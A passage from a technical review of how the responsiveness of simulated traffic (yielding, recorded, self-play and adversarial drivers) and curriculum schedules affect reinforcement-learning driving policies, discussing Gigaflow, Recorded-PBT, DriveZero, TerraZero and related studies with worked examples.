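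Gigaflow also filters the encounters the policy learns from. Late in training, most driving is routine and the value network predicts its outcome well, so most advantages are close to zero. Before each PPO update, the system discards up to 80% of the samples, those with advantages closest to zero. An encounter with a driver who unexpectedly fails to yield should usually be kept, because it turns out much worse than predicted. The filter can therefore give rare, uncooperative drivers more influence on learning without making them more common in the simulation.

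The finished policy appears to distinguish between drivers. In one scripted scene, where it has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, it turns if the car yields and waits if the car keeps its speed. This is the same rule that did best at the crossing. In another scene, it moves out of the way of an aggressive cut-in. The network has no memory, so it must be relying on the other car's speed and distance at that moment.

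Tests on outside benchmarks show less directly how much the policy relies on other drivers. Without further training, the policy beat the best earlier results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then reviewed its collisions in nuPlan and Waymax. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. They attributed nine to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four to replayed pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. About 104 came from unavoidable moves by the simulated traffic, such as swerving into the ego vehicle, and 78 were already under way when the scene began. The policy was at fault in the remaining five, which were avoidable.

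These numbers are very low, but the surrounding vehicles in both benchmarks followed versions of IDM, so a car behind would usually brake for the ego vehicle. A policy that relied on this braking would have lost few points for it.

The best-known result is also poor evidence of what happens when other drivers don't cooperate. In a long simulated run, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents. But every driver was a copy of the policy, and the team had reduced the noise in the simulation and set all the drivers' reward weights to prioritise safety. The run shows that such traffic can go for a very long time without an incident.

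The benchmark comparisons tested one finished policy against planners from other teams, which differed in data, methods and amount of training as well as in traffic. Measuring the effect of the mixed priorities would take a second run in which every driver has the same priorities. That experiment is affordable, because a full run of 1.6 billion km costs less than $8,000 at the quoted rate of under $5 per million km.

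It is also now open to researchers outside Apple. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released training code and trained agents from a collaboration between the car-parts maker Valeo, the research group KE:SAI and a laboratory at New York University. Their agents train in self-play on CARLA's maps alone, using one GPU instead of the original eight, and match Gigaflow's benchmark performance. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a separate attempt that fell short of that performance. With the open code, a researcher could fix the collision weight, vary the share of careless drivers, or lower that share on a schedule, and change nothing else.

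### Replaying partners that would otherwise give way

*Recorded-PBT* (ICML 2026) comes much closer to isolating the effect of responsiveness. It starts from population-based training (PBT), in which the ego policy trains against a varied set of fully trained agents. The variety is meant to prepare the policy for drivers it has never encountered, which self-play with identical copies does less well.

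An agent that has finished training still reacts to other vehicles. It can brake when the ego vehicle cuts in, and the ego vehicle's training then reinforces the cut-in, just as it does among cars that always brake. A larger population of agents does not remove this problem if most of them can avoid a crash. Better-trained agents could make it worse, because they prevent more of the crashes that the ego vehicle's mistakes would otherwise cause.

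In *Recorded-PBT*, the partners still vary but do not react to the ego vehicle, because their paths are recorded in advance and played back while the ego policy trains. A cut-in that needs the other driver to brake therefore ends in a crash unless the partner happened to slow down at that moment in the recording. Playback also takes less computation, because the simulator does not have to determine each partner's decisions.

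Replayed partners follow paths recorded from trained agents, whereas the usual log replay uses paths recorded from real traffic. A developer can therefore choose which agents to record, including bold or erratic drivers that are rare on real roads.

An invented example, with the same rewards as at the crossing (1 for going safely, −10 for a collision, 0.6 for waiting), shows how much difference playback could make. Suppose a partner left to itself slows down and leaves the crossing free in 30% of encounters. If the ego vehicle pushes in, the live partner reacts, and the crossing is free in 98%. A recorded partner can't react, so the figure stays at 30%. Suppose also that the ego vehicle sees early braking in 80% of the encounters where the partner was going to leave the crossing free anyway, and in 1% of the rest. The average rewards are then:

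| Policy | Live partners | Recorded partners |
|---|---|---|
| Always go | 0.78 | −6.7 |
| Always wait | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Go only on early braking | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training with live partners favours always going, while training with recordings favours going only when the other car brakes early. Both policies do worse in the other kind of traffic, but the one trained with live partners loses far more. It crashes in 70% of its encounters with recorded partners, whereas the policy trained with recordings loses 0.08 per encounter among live ones.

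The example also shows how a recorded partner differs from a driver who never yields. The recorded partner has zero responsiveness because it never adjusts to the ego vehicle, but it still leaves the crossing free some of the time, and the policy can learn to recognise and use those openings.

The result also depends on the choice of recordings. When the recorded partners leave the crossing free in 30% of encounters, going when a partner brakes early beats always waiting by only 0.02, so training could easily miss the advantage and produce a policy that waits for everyone. If they left it free in 60% of encounters, going when a partner brakes early would earn 0.75, and the advantage would be much easier to find.

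*Recorded-PBT* compares the two kinds of training in a matrix game, where a table gives the players' payoffs for each combination of moves, and in a driving simulator with many agents. In both, the policy trained on recordings had fewer collisions and more successes than the conventionally trained one when its partners did not react. In driving, those partners included replayed human drivers. The policy trained on recordings remained competitive when its partners did react.

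The two methods differ mainly in whether the other cars react, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of responsive traffic. However, playback also changes the situations the policy meets because, as in log replay, the recorded cars were responding to an ego vehicle that drove differently.

A policy trained with recorded partners should do well against other partners that don't react, because it trained with partners of that kind. The human recordings are a better test, since people drive differently from trained agents. The reactive test is more persuasive still, because the policy trained on recorded partners performed about as well as the conventional policy, which had the advantage of familiarity with reactive traffic.

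The likely drawback of training among recorded cars is caution. *Recorded-PBT* describes the behaviour it promotes as more conservative, which is useful at a crossing where gaps appear on their own. In a dense queue, however, a gap may appear only after a driver starts to edge in and someone makes room. Recorded cars never make room, so a policy trained only among them cannot learn that edging in works. Yadav and Meisen (2026) make a related criticism in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, arguing that log replay encourages a car to wait passively for a gap that is guaranteed to come instead of negotiating for one.

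*Recorded-PBT* is therefore good evidence for training with partners that don't react, but it doesn't test whether responsiveness should fall gradually, because its partners are unresponsive throughout training.

### Training entirely among recorded humans

DriveMLP, the policy that Canevaro and colleagues trained to stay close to a human driver's path, also never meets a car that reacts to it, because its reward depends on log replay. At each step, that reward includes the term

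$$\exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{\delta}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here *δ* is the distance between the ego vehicle and the human driver's position at that moment, *κ* is the distance the human covered in that step, and *α* sets how strict the comparison is. A second term compares their speeds. When other cars react to the ego vehicle, this reward could steer it into a crash. For example, if the ego vehicle reaches a junction late, another car may go first. The human's path, which crossed ahead of that car, would now lead into it, and the reward would still favour following that path.

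Dividing by *κ* makes the same error reduce the reward more at low speed. With *α* set to 0.1 for illustration and steps of a tenth of a second, an error of half a metre leaves 95% of this term at 10 m/s but only 61% at 1 m/s. Errors therefore reduce the reward most when the human was creeping forward or waiting for someone, which is when much of the negotiation between drivers happens.

Training also ends the episode, with a fixed penalty, if the ego vehicle leaves the road, hits something or strays too far from the human's path. This keeps the policy in situations where the recorded traffic still makes sense. The recording also includes other drivers' reactions to the human. If the car behind braked to make room when the human merged, it brakes in every replay, so a policy that copies the merge always has room. Recorded traffic can therefore teach a policy to expect help from others, as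 long as the policy drives much as the human did. The policy learns that other cars won't brake for it only when it departs from the human's driving, and in this setup such departures soon end the episode.

DriveMLP nevertheless coped well with cars that react. On Val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenes, its score fell 3.9 points, from 90.4 in non-reactive traffic to 86.5 in reactive traffic. Four planners trained to imitate recorded drivers lost between 7.1 and 10.8 points on the same change. In the *CaRL* test described earlier, the human's path lost more than any of these planners, so DriveMLP must have learned to do more than retrace that path.

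Canevaro and colleagues suggest that ordinary imitation picks up correlations between other cars' positions and the right action that hold in the logs but fail once those cars react. DriveMLP practises controlling the car and sees the consequences, which may make it depend less on such patterns. In a comparison using the same network, plain imitation scored 53.6 in non-reactive traffic and 32.4 in reactive traffic. The comparison is strong evidence that practice works better than imitation, but it varied only the training method, not the training traffic. It therefore cannot show whether DriveMLP would have done better or worse if trained with reacting cars, and this reward makes that test impossible.

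An older paper, *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl, 2021), supports the same conclusion. It assumes that the ego vehicle never affects its surroundings. This makes recorded driving much more useful, because the other cars' movements come from the log, only the ego vehicle's own motion needs modelling, and a program can compute the value of each possible action. A camera-based policy was then trained to match these values. It took first place on the CARLA leaderboard at the time, even though the other cars there react to the ego vehicle. Its driving score was 25% higher than the previous best, and it used a fortieth of the data.

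Policies trained among unresponsive cars have thus transferred fairly well to responsive ones. The Waymax policy trained among braking cars crashed almost four times as often when tested among recorded ones. This fits the crossing example, where wrongly expecting help leads to far larger losses than wrongly expecting none. But the three systems differ in almost every respect, and recorded traffic also causes some crashes that no policy could avoid, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

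### Mixing several kinds of traffic

Some developers put responsive and recorded traffic in the same scene. *DriveZero*, from the car maker Xiaomi, has a reinforcement-learning component called DriveRL, whose simulator can control each surrounding agent separately with a log, a rule or a learned policy. In the method section's training set-up, vehicles follow an approximation of IDM, while pedestrians and other non-vehicles replay their logs. A small subset of vehicles may follow a front-vehicle braking rule, presumably to make the ego vehicle practise keeping its distance. The "mixed50" configuration mentioned earlier also puts cars on log replay.

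Three details of DriveRL affect what the policy can learn from this mixture. First, the policy observes each road user at five moments over the last 0.8 seconds, so unlike the memoryless self-play policies described so far, it can detect that a car has just begun to brake.

Second, a serious safety failure ends the episode, and the policy loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. Good driving earns up to 1/110 per step over 110 steps, so a crash halfway through loses the policy up to half a point in addition to the penalty. The policy can no longer push through another car and carry on to the goal, which could still be worthwhile in the self-play set-up of Cornelisse and colleagues.

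The third is a check on cars that enter the scene late. In a recording, a car may appear several seconds after the start. By then the ego vehicle may be somewhere the human never was, and the new car could appear on top of it. DriveRL therefore releases a late arrival only if it would not hit anything and the ego vehicle is within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of its logged position and heading. This removes a class of unsolvable scenarios, but it probably also means that a policy that drives differently from the human meets fewer late arrivals, and so less traffic, than one that stays near the log.

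DriveRL can also let the policy it is training control some of the surrounding vehicles. This self-play option is off by default, but Xiaomi uses it for the version that drives real cars, reasoning that neither rule-based nor recorded vehicles respond to the ego vehicle as people do. Self-play helped only slightly on nuPlan. *DriveZero* attributes this to the benchmark, where IDM drives the background vehicles, so more natural interaction does not raise the score.

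That explanation is plausible, and it would apply equally to nuPlan's non-reactive mode, where cars cannot negotiate. But the gain on nuPlan would also be small if self-play added little. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a test among more human-like drivers, such as the learned ones in nuPlan-R. The self-play comparison bears more directly on traffic than any other in *DriveZero*. The main results do not isolate the effect of self-play, because they compare the whole system with other teams' planners.

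DriveRL still scores well, averaging 93.0 over three sets of nuPlan scenes in both traffic modes. A short search at decision time raises this slightly, to 93.6, by trying several actions and replacing the policy's first choice if another looks clearly better. The search assumes that traffic is unresponsive, with every other car keeping its current turn rate and acceleration, even though most cars in training braked for the vehicle ahead.

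In TerraZero, Wu and colleagues criticise Gigaflow for filling its roads only with policy-driven agents and immobile obstacles, which leaves out construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Their own simulator combines self-play with eight generators of rule-based road users, which add parked cars, reactive cars, cars driven by a planner, clusters of crashed vehicles, roadworks, and pedestrians who cross with or without permission. Each episode can use any subset of these generators. TerraZero also uses "population play" to break the symmetry of training a policy against identical copies of itself.

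Not all of these additions teach the policy about drivers who may refuse to yield. A crashed car is plainly stationary, so the policy has to learn to steer around it but has little to predict. Assertive IDM cars and jaywalkers are closer to the problem at the crossing because their next moves are uncertain.

According to Wu and colleagues, one TerraZero policy ranked first on both Val14 and InterPlan, a benchmark of rare and interactive situations. The InterPlan result may partly reflect familiarity, because the generators produce the same kinds of situation that InterPlan tests. The system also changes much more than traffic. It randomises reward weights, vehicle dynamics, vehicle sizes and traffic signals, and it trains on real street layouts from Waymo and nuPlan as well as on synthetic towns.

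OpenGigaflow raises a further doubt about how much the mixture contributes. Charraut and colleagues report that their agents match the benchmark performance of both TerraZero and DriveZero, although they trained only on CARLA's maps. Perhaps the quantity of self-play makes up for less varied traffic. These benchmarks may also no longer distinguish between good policies that have learned to deal with other drivers in different ways.

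The most direct comparison of mixtures comes from outside reinforcement learning. Yadav and Meisen train a model to predict where the ego vehicle should go over the next six seconds. The model first drives in simulation for two seconds on its own predictions, which usually takes it somewhat off course. It must then predict a path back to the one the human drove. While it drives, a random subset of the surrounding agents reacts to it and the rest replay their logs. A second learned model controls the reacting agents, giving each a goal taken from its real path so that it doesn't wander off.

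A mix of reacting and replayed agents gave the best balance. The reacting agents respond immediately to the ego vehicle, and the replayed ones keep the scene stable over longer periods. The paper's larger figures compare training in simulation with learning from fixed recordings. Training in simulation reduced collision rates by up to 27% on one dataset and 79.5% on another.

Within that method, the share of reacting cars can change while the rest of the training stays the same, so it isolates the effect of traffic better than the results for DriveZero or TerraZero do. The findings transfer only loosely to reinforcement learning. The model is always trained to match the human's path, so reacting traffic changes the situations it practises in but gives it no incentive to push in when other cars would give way. A policy that learns from rewards has that incentive, and the best mixture for it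 could contain many more cars that don't react.

Yadav and Meisen evaluated every version in log replay, because with reacting cars the score would depend partly on how well the second model drove them. The hybrid performed best, although one would expect this test to favour training on replayed traffic alone. This suggests that some practice with responsive drivers helps even when the other cars do not respond. Log replay cannot measure whether such practice also makes the car better at negotiating with drivers who do respond.

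## Experiments with schedules fixed in advance

In the experiments so far, developers chose a mixture of traffic and kept it throughout training. The responsiveness schedule below changes the mixture as the policy improves. The developer writes the rules for these changes before training starts, and the policy's success rate determines only when they apply.

### A schedule with safeguards

1. Start at *q* = 1, so that every surrounding agent yields.
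2. After each round of training, test the policy in 1,000 new episodes at the current *q*. An episode is a success if the ego vehicle reaches its goal within a time limit and without a collision.
3. If more than 80% of episodes succeed, lower *q* by 0.05. If fewer than 50% succeed, raise *q* by 0.05 (but never above 1) and restore the copy of the policy that last passed. Otherwise leave *q* alone.
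4. Take 80% of training episodes from the current level of *q* and 20% from levels the policy has already passed.
5. Stop lowering *q* at 0.3, before waiting for everyone becomes the best policy at the crossing.

Seven rounds might go like this, with invented success rates and one conflict per episode:

| Round | *q* | Success | Next *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 64% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 86% | 0.95 |
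| 3 | 0.95 | 83% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 72% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 81% | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 47% | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 82% | 0.85 |

The traffic alone can't explain the collapse in round 6. If a policy succeeds at rate *a* with drivers who yield and at rate *b* with drivers who don't, its overall success rate is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Lowering *q* by 0.05 can therefore lower an unchanged policy's success rate by at most 5 percentage points. A fall from 81% to 47% means the policy itself got worse during training, perhaps because it began waiting for everyone and running out of time. Raising *q* again would correct that only slowly, so the third rule also restores the earlier copy of the policy.

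The 80% gate keeps *q* from falling before the policy can drive, but it is a poor check on whether the policy relies on other drivers. At the crossing, a policy that always goes succeeds whenever the other driver yields. It would score about 95%, 90% and 85% at the first three levels below 1, so the gate would not stop it until *q* reached 0.8. A second gate, requiring 80% success with the drivers who don't yield, would stop it at 0.95. The time limit catches the opposite fault, a policy that waits for everyone. Without the limit, that policy would eventually get across in every episode and pass every gate.

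The number of test attempts also affects how reliably a threshold screens out weaker policies. *D'BEAST* (2026) trains a driving agent in CARLA through six stages, from a straight road to a loop with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The agent advances when it reaches the goal from at least 16 of 20 starting positions, which is also an 80% threshold. With only 20 attempts, a policy whose true success rate is 70% passes about 24% of the time, whereas with 1,000 attempts it would almost never pass. The wide band between 50% and 80% also keeps small fluctuations from moving *q* up and down.

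Including earlier traffic in every batch protects against forgetting. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested this safeguard on language models learning logic problems by reinforcement learning. Replaying 20% earlier material helped most clearly on the earlier or easier problems, and its effect on harder ones was inconsistent. In driving, the safeguard is further limited because the policy can't observe *q*. When *q* has fallen to 0.5, the levels already passed average 0.775, and the whole batch averages about 0.56. At that average, waiting is still the best choice for a policy that can't tell drivers apart, so the polite episodes preserve the habit of going only if the policy can recognise a polite driver.

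The gate also works only if most episodes are solvable. If a collision is unavoidable in a quarter of them, success can never exceed 75% and *q* never falls. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such scenes also make the policy over-cautious, because it receives a large penalty whatever it does. They trained their scenario generator to favor dangerous scenes that a rule-based expert could survive. The resulting policy crashed in 14.8% of normal test scenes, compared with 16.0% after ordinary adversarial training. That difference is smaller than the reported spread, but the policy also needed 27% fewer training steps to bring its crash rate below 16%.

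### Timetables

A developer can also lower *q* on a fixed schedule instead of using gates. *CORAL* (2026) uses a fixed schedule of five stages for urban driving. Routes grow from 10–20 metres to 100–150 metres, and the rules for ending an episode become stricter. In Stage 1 the car can spend 2.25 seconds on the pavement before the episode ends, but in Stage 4 only 0.7 seconds. A fixed schedule gives every run the same curriculum, which makes runs easier to compare. The drawback, acknowledged in *CORAL*, is that the schedule doesn't adjust to how quickly the policy learns each stage in a particular run.

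The closest published timetable to a responsiveness schedule is in *CurricuVLM* (2025). At step *t* of *T*, each new episode is a safety-critical one with probability

$$p_t=\min\left(\kappa\,\frac{t}{T}\,p_{\max},\ p_{\max}\right).$$

For example, if κ = 2 and the cap is 0.4, the share of dangerous episodes reaches 20% a quarter of the way through training and 40% at the halfway point, then stays there. The other 60% are still regular driving, which serves the same purpose as keeping earlier traffic in every batch.

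The content of the dangerous episodes does depend on the policy. A vision-language model describes the policy's recent safety failures, and GPT-4o looks for a pattern in them, such as trouble with cars merging from the side. The system then generates several plausible paths for a nearby car and picks the one most likely to exploit that weakness and cause a collision with the ego vehicle, based on the policy's recent driving.

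But *q* hardly changes. The regular scenes already use log replay, in which other vehicles don't react to the self-driving car, so the schedule goes straight from non-reactive to adversarial traffic and skips the stage where other vehicles yield.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) begins with responsive IDM cars but replaces them all at once. A policy first trains among the IDM cars, an adversary then trains to make that policy fail, and finally an ego policy trains among the adversaries. If that last policy starts from scratch, the IDM cars only help to produce the adversary, and no single policy trains in both kinds of traffic.

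### Turning up the pressure on the highway

In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026), Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues at PlusAI, which develops self-driving lorries, make training harder in several ways at once. They trained one policy to drive every car and articulated lorry on 22 simulated stretches of American highway, each about 500 metres long.

The schedule depends on a progress variable *ρ*, which rises from 0 to 1. It multiplies the collision penalty by 1 + 1.69*ρ*, so the penalty grows to 2.69 times its original size, from about 30% to 82% of the full reward for reaching the goal. A separate reward for getting closer to the goal is multiplied by 1 − *ρ* and disappears by the end. The goal reward also becomes stricter. By the end, a vehicle that arrives at the wrong speed and angle gets only 1% of it.

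Traffic also becomes denser late in training. The average number of vehicles rises from 16 to 32 in the fastest scenes and from 176 to 200 in the slowest. The share of vehicles whose goals require a lane change rises from 40% to 50%, or to 60% in the fastest scenes.

These changes make conflicts more frequent, but they probably don't lower *q*. Every driver is a copy of the policy, so a higher collision penalty also gives the other drivers more reason to yield. The rule for assigning blame strengthens this effect, because when one vehicle is clearly behind the other, only the one behind is penalized. A driver who sees someone cut in therefore has a strong incentive to brake. A higher penalty does affect the policy's own choices much as a lower *q* would, as it did at the crossing.

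In tests on 512 recorded German highway scenes that it had not trained on, the finished policy reached its goal without causing a collision with another vehicle in 96.3% of cases. Qiu and colleagues also list results for versions without their modified form of PPO (91.9%), without a correction for crowded scenes (87.3%) and without the curriculum (83.9%). If each version lacks only the named component, the curriculum adds 12.4 percentage points. If the removals accumulate down the list, it adds 3.4.

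Whichever version is used for comparison, most of the curriculum's benefit came from keeping the car on the road. Without the curriculum, collisions with the road edge rose to 7.8%, from 1.2% for the full system or 1.1% for the version listed just before. Collisions with other vehicles were 2.3%, worse than the full system's 0.7% but better than that earlier version's 3.7%. This is reasonable evidence that the whole package stabilises training, but not that it teaches a policy to deal with uncooperative drivers. The comparison also removes the curriculum without testing it in another order.

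In PlusAI's account of its own training, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, self-play runs until the simulated vehicles behave naturally, which includes letting others merge without being programmed to. The developers then "turn up the pressure" by giving many vehicles conflicting goals, for example by ordering 60% of them to change lanes at the same time. The company's lorry-driving system practises in this traffic.

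That creates many conflicts quickly, and a driver who urgently needs to change lanes has less room to help anyone else. But these are still drivers who learned to cooperate. PlusAI doesn't measure what the added pressure achieves, so its account is useful as a description of practice but not as evidence that the order works.

### Staged curricula from 2019 to 2022

Older curricula changed the traffic in a few large steps, and several moved from simple traffic to more interactive traffic. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) began with 20,000 episodes in which one learning car drove among scripted ones. The scripted cars followed the right of way strictly, never yielding to a merging car and always giving way to a car on the main road. In the next 50,000 episodes, eight cars shared the policy and learned to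 deal with one another.

The same curriculum changed *q* in different directions depending on the learner's position. For a learner joining from the side road, *q* rose, because nobody yielded at first and some drivers did later. For a learner on the main road, *q* started at 1 and probably fell.

As a control, Hu and colleagues trained a policy for all 70,000 episodes without the scripted stage. It succeeded in 77% of 100 test scenarios, compared with 100% for the staged policy. A policy trained only in the scripted stage succeeded in 93%, but it drove more slowly and often held up the traffic behind it. The staged policy also controlled the other cars in these tests, so the directly trained policy had to drive among unfamiliar partners. The stages differed in more than traffic, because only the second included a shared objective for smooth traffic flow. The result supports training in stages,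 but it can't show that scripted cars should come first.

Bouton and colleagues started with lighter traffic because a merging policy trained directly in dense traffic learned to stay still in the merge lane, which avoids collisions but never completes the merge. Raising the density gradually solved this. They mention a reward for moving forward as an alternative, but found the curriculum more practical. Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues first trained their cars on an empty road. Their success rate was 94%, but it fell to 69% when the cars' partners came from separate training runs.

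In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2019), Tang trained a policy against a growing pool of opponents to keep it from exploiting IDM cars that yield too readily. The first stage used only IDM cars. The second used 30% IDM cars, 30% copies of the first-stage policy and 40% copies of the policy still learning. The third added the second-stage policy and cut the IDM cars to 10%. The crash penalty also rose from 100 to 500 over the first 1,000 updates.

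After the first stage, the policy merged successfully in 95% of trials among IDM cars but in only 77% when learned policies drove half the cars, and its collision rate rose from 4% to 12%. After the third stage, it succeeded in 95% of trials in that same mixed traffic and 98% in the broadest mix. It still succeeded in 93% among IDM cars alone, which shows little sign of forgetting, perhaps because some IDM cars had stayed in the training pool. The study includes no policy trained on the final mix from the beginning, so the improvement could be due entirely to the variety of opponents rather than the order in which they were introduced.

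In *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) made the other driver's style harder to infer as training progressed. Their ego vehicle meets an oncoming car at a gap too narrow for both. Early in training, aggressive drivers start close to the gap and conservative ones far from it, so the policy can infer driving style from position. Later phases move the two groups' starting positions closer together, so the policy has to infer style from how the other car moves.

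This raises the difficulty without changing how many drivers yield. At the crossing with *q* = 0.9, a policy that goes only when the other driver brakes early would earn 0.877 if 1% of the unyielding drivers braked early. If 20% did, it would earn 0.676, not much better than always waiting. Wang and colleagues did not test their policy without the curriculum, so the curriculum's contribution is unknown. The idea still suits a responsiveness schedule, since a policy could learn to use an obvious cue before it has to rely on a subtle one.

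*Policy Optimization to Learn Adaptive Motion Primitives in Path Planning* (Angulo, Panov and Yakovlev, 2022) trains a simulated car to manoeuvre first in an empty area, then among fixed obstacles, and finally with an adversarial moving obstacle whose path will very probably cross the car's. The car advances to the next stage when it solves 80% of its tasks. After about 300 million steps, the staged policy had a reward of almost 30, while one trained with the moving obstacle from the start had reached 13 and was still improving. The stages therefore saved training time, but they may not have changed how good the policy could eventually become, and a constant mix of all three settings might have saved as much time.

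### How to test whether the order matters

Testing the effect of order requires three groups of policies that train on the same traffic in different sequences. One group trains with *q* falling from 1 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05, another with *q* rising from 0.3 to 1, and the third with a constant mix of all 15 levels in every batch. Each group must spend the same number of simulator steps at each level. Success gates would make these numbers unequal, because groups that learned faster would move on sooner. A researcher could instead run the gated schedule first, record how many steps it used at each level, and give the other groups the same totals.

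If each episode contains one conflict, the constant mix is equivalent to a constant *q* of 0.65, because the policy can't observe which level a driver came from. With several conflicts per episode, the two differ because the mix includes some scenes where everyone yields and others where most drivers refuse.

The traffic at the end of training could also distort the result. The falling group finishes among drivers who rarely yield, so it might do well with them only because it trained with them most recently. To rule this out, all three groups should finish with an identical period of mixed traffic. The researcher would then test them at several fixed values of *q* and report collisions and waiting times separately, since a single score could hide a policy that had become too cautious.

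No published driving study appears to have made this comparison, although it need not take much computing time. Bouton and colleagues trained their merging policy in about 40 minutes, so ten runs for each of the three groups would take about 20 hours at that rate. The closest driving experiment is the control in Hu and colleagues, which matches the number of episodes but not the traffic in them. Mei and colleagues and *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) both compare a constant mix of scenarios with one that adapts to the policy, which tests the effect of adaptation rather than order.

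Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) ran almost exactly this test outside driving in *Curriculum Learning as Transport*. They trained small language models on synthetic tasks ordered from easy to hard, ordered from hard to easy, or mixed in constant proportions. All three schedules gave the same total exposure to each difficulty level. On the hardest level, easy-to-hard beat hard-to-easy in 92 of 99 conditions. The constant mix averaged about the same as easy-to-hard overall, but did better on easy problems and worse on hard ones. Curricula that focused sharply on the easiest problems at the start and the hardest at the end could collapse if they moved too fast or too slowly. This is another reason to keep several levels of traffic in each batch.

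These models learned from fixed examples, whereas a driving policy's own actions determine which situations it meets. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* is closer to driving in that respect, because its models learned by reinforcement. As in the earlier study, they did best on the kind of problem they had practised last, whether hard or easy, so recency may explain much of the effect in both studies. Neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy training did as well overall as a uniform mix.

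Order can also affect how reliably training works. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) arranged the segments of one game level in their original order, in reverse and in ten random orders. With the original order, all ten runs learned the level, and the average win rate was 94.7%. The random orders averaged 89.0%, and the worst fell to 64.5% after one of its runs failed. But the best random order, which put the easy opening segment last, reached 95.2%, so training did not have to start with the easiest part.

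If driving follows the same pattern, a falling *q* should produce a policy that copes well with drivers who refuse to yield but takes less advantage of drivers who yield. A constant mix could perform as well on average. The best argument for the schedule would then be that fewer training runs fail, and a researcher would need to run each version many times to detect that difference.

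## Experiments with schedules that adapt to the policy

The methods in this section use the policy's particular mistakes to choose the traffic, as *CurricuVLM* did for its dangerous episodes. In the gated schedule described earlier, the policy's success rate determines when *q* falls, but which mistakes it makes has no effect on the traffic.

These experiments all run some version of the same loop. The policy drives through a batch of scenes, and the program records how each one went. A scoring rule gives each scene a number based on its record. The program then picks high-scoring scenes more often, edits them into new ones, or trains an adversary to create similar difficulties. The policy trains on the result for a while, and then the program measures it again, because every update to the policy makes the old scores less accurate and a merge that it failed 50,000 steps ago may now be routine.

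### Which scenes count as useful

The scoring rule determines which scenes the policy practises. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* uses positive value loss, which averages the advantage *A* over the *T* steps of an episode but counts every negative value as zero:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max(A_t,\,0).$$

A scene therefore scores highly if the policy sometimes does much better there than its value network predicted. Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0, and the policy succeeds with probability *p*, which the network predicts correctly. A success then beats the prediction by 1 − *p* and happens with probability *p*, so the score at the start of the scene is *p*(1 − *p*). This equals learnability, the measure from the theory section that peaks when the policy succeeds half the time.

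*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* compares seven rules, including both of these. A third rule scores each scene by the best return so far minus the predicted return. In the simple case, this score is zero until the policy first succeeds and 1 − *p* afterward. Mei and colleagues weight each scene by its predicted chance of failure, which is 1 − *p* from the start.

| How often the policy succeeds | Positive value loss, or learnability | Best return so far minus prediction | Predicted failure |
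|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The rules differ most in how they treat scenes the policy has never solved. Only the predicted-failure rule selects these scenes, and it ranks them highest. A developer who uses this rule therefore needs another way to exclude impossible scenes.

None of these scores depends directly on *q*. A scene can score highly because a driver refuses to yield, but also because the road is crowded or has a sharp bend.

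### A teacher that drives the surrounding cars

*Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an adaptive responsiveness schedule. The experiments used CARLA, at junctions without traffic lights. One network, the teacher, drives all the surrounding cars, and the ego policy is its student. A setting *λ*, with nine levels 0.25 apart, controls how the teacher's cars treat the ego vehicle. At *λ* = 1 they help it, at 0 they pursue their own goals, and at −1 they obstruct it.

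The teacher learns these behaviours from its reward. With the settings in the paper, each surrounding car receives

$$(1-K)\,\max(0.1,\,1-|\lambda|)\,R_{\text{own}}+K\,\lambda\,R_{\text{ego}},\qquad K=e^{-d^2/50}.$$

*R*<sub>own</sub> rewards the car's own driving, including progress and collision avoidance. *R*<sub>ego</sub> is the ego vehicle's reward, and *d* is the distance between the two cars in metres. *K* falls from 0.61 at 5 metres to 0.14 at 10 metres and 0.01 at 15 metres, so even at *λ* = −1, a car 15 metres away gains almost no reward by getting in the ego vehicle's way.

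At *λ* = 0, a surrounding car should act only in its own interest, which includes not crashing. But this weighting multiplies the car's own reward by 1 − *K*, which shrinks as the car approaches the ego vehicle. If the centres of the two cars are 4 metres apart when they collide, the surrounding car receives only 27% of its normal collision penalty. Self-interested traffic may therefore drive rather carelessly around the ego vehicle.

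Training alternates between the two networks, with each learning while the other stays fixed. The teacher trains for ten iterations with *λ* drawn at random. A recalibration step then tests the ego policy at every level to find a suitable starting point, and the ego policy trains for ten iterations. *λ* drops by one level if the ego policy succeeds in more than 75% of episodes, and goes back up if it succeeds in fewer than 25%. The ego policy also has a 30% chance of practising an easier level, to prevent forgetting.

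In the example scenes at *λ* = 1, only the car directly in front of the ego vehicle moves, to get out of its way. At *λ* = 0, half the cars enter the junction, and at *λ* = −1 they all enter at once. The average speed of the surrounding cars rises from 0.84 m/s at the easiest level to 2.39 m/s at the hardest. The curriculum therefore increases the amount of moving traffic as well as its hostility, and the easy levels give the policy little practice at judging whether an approaching car will yield.

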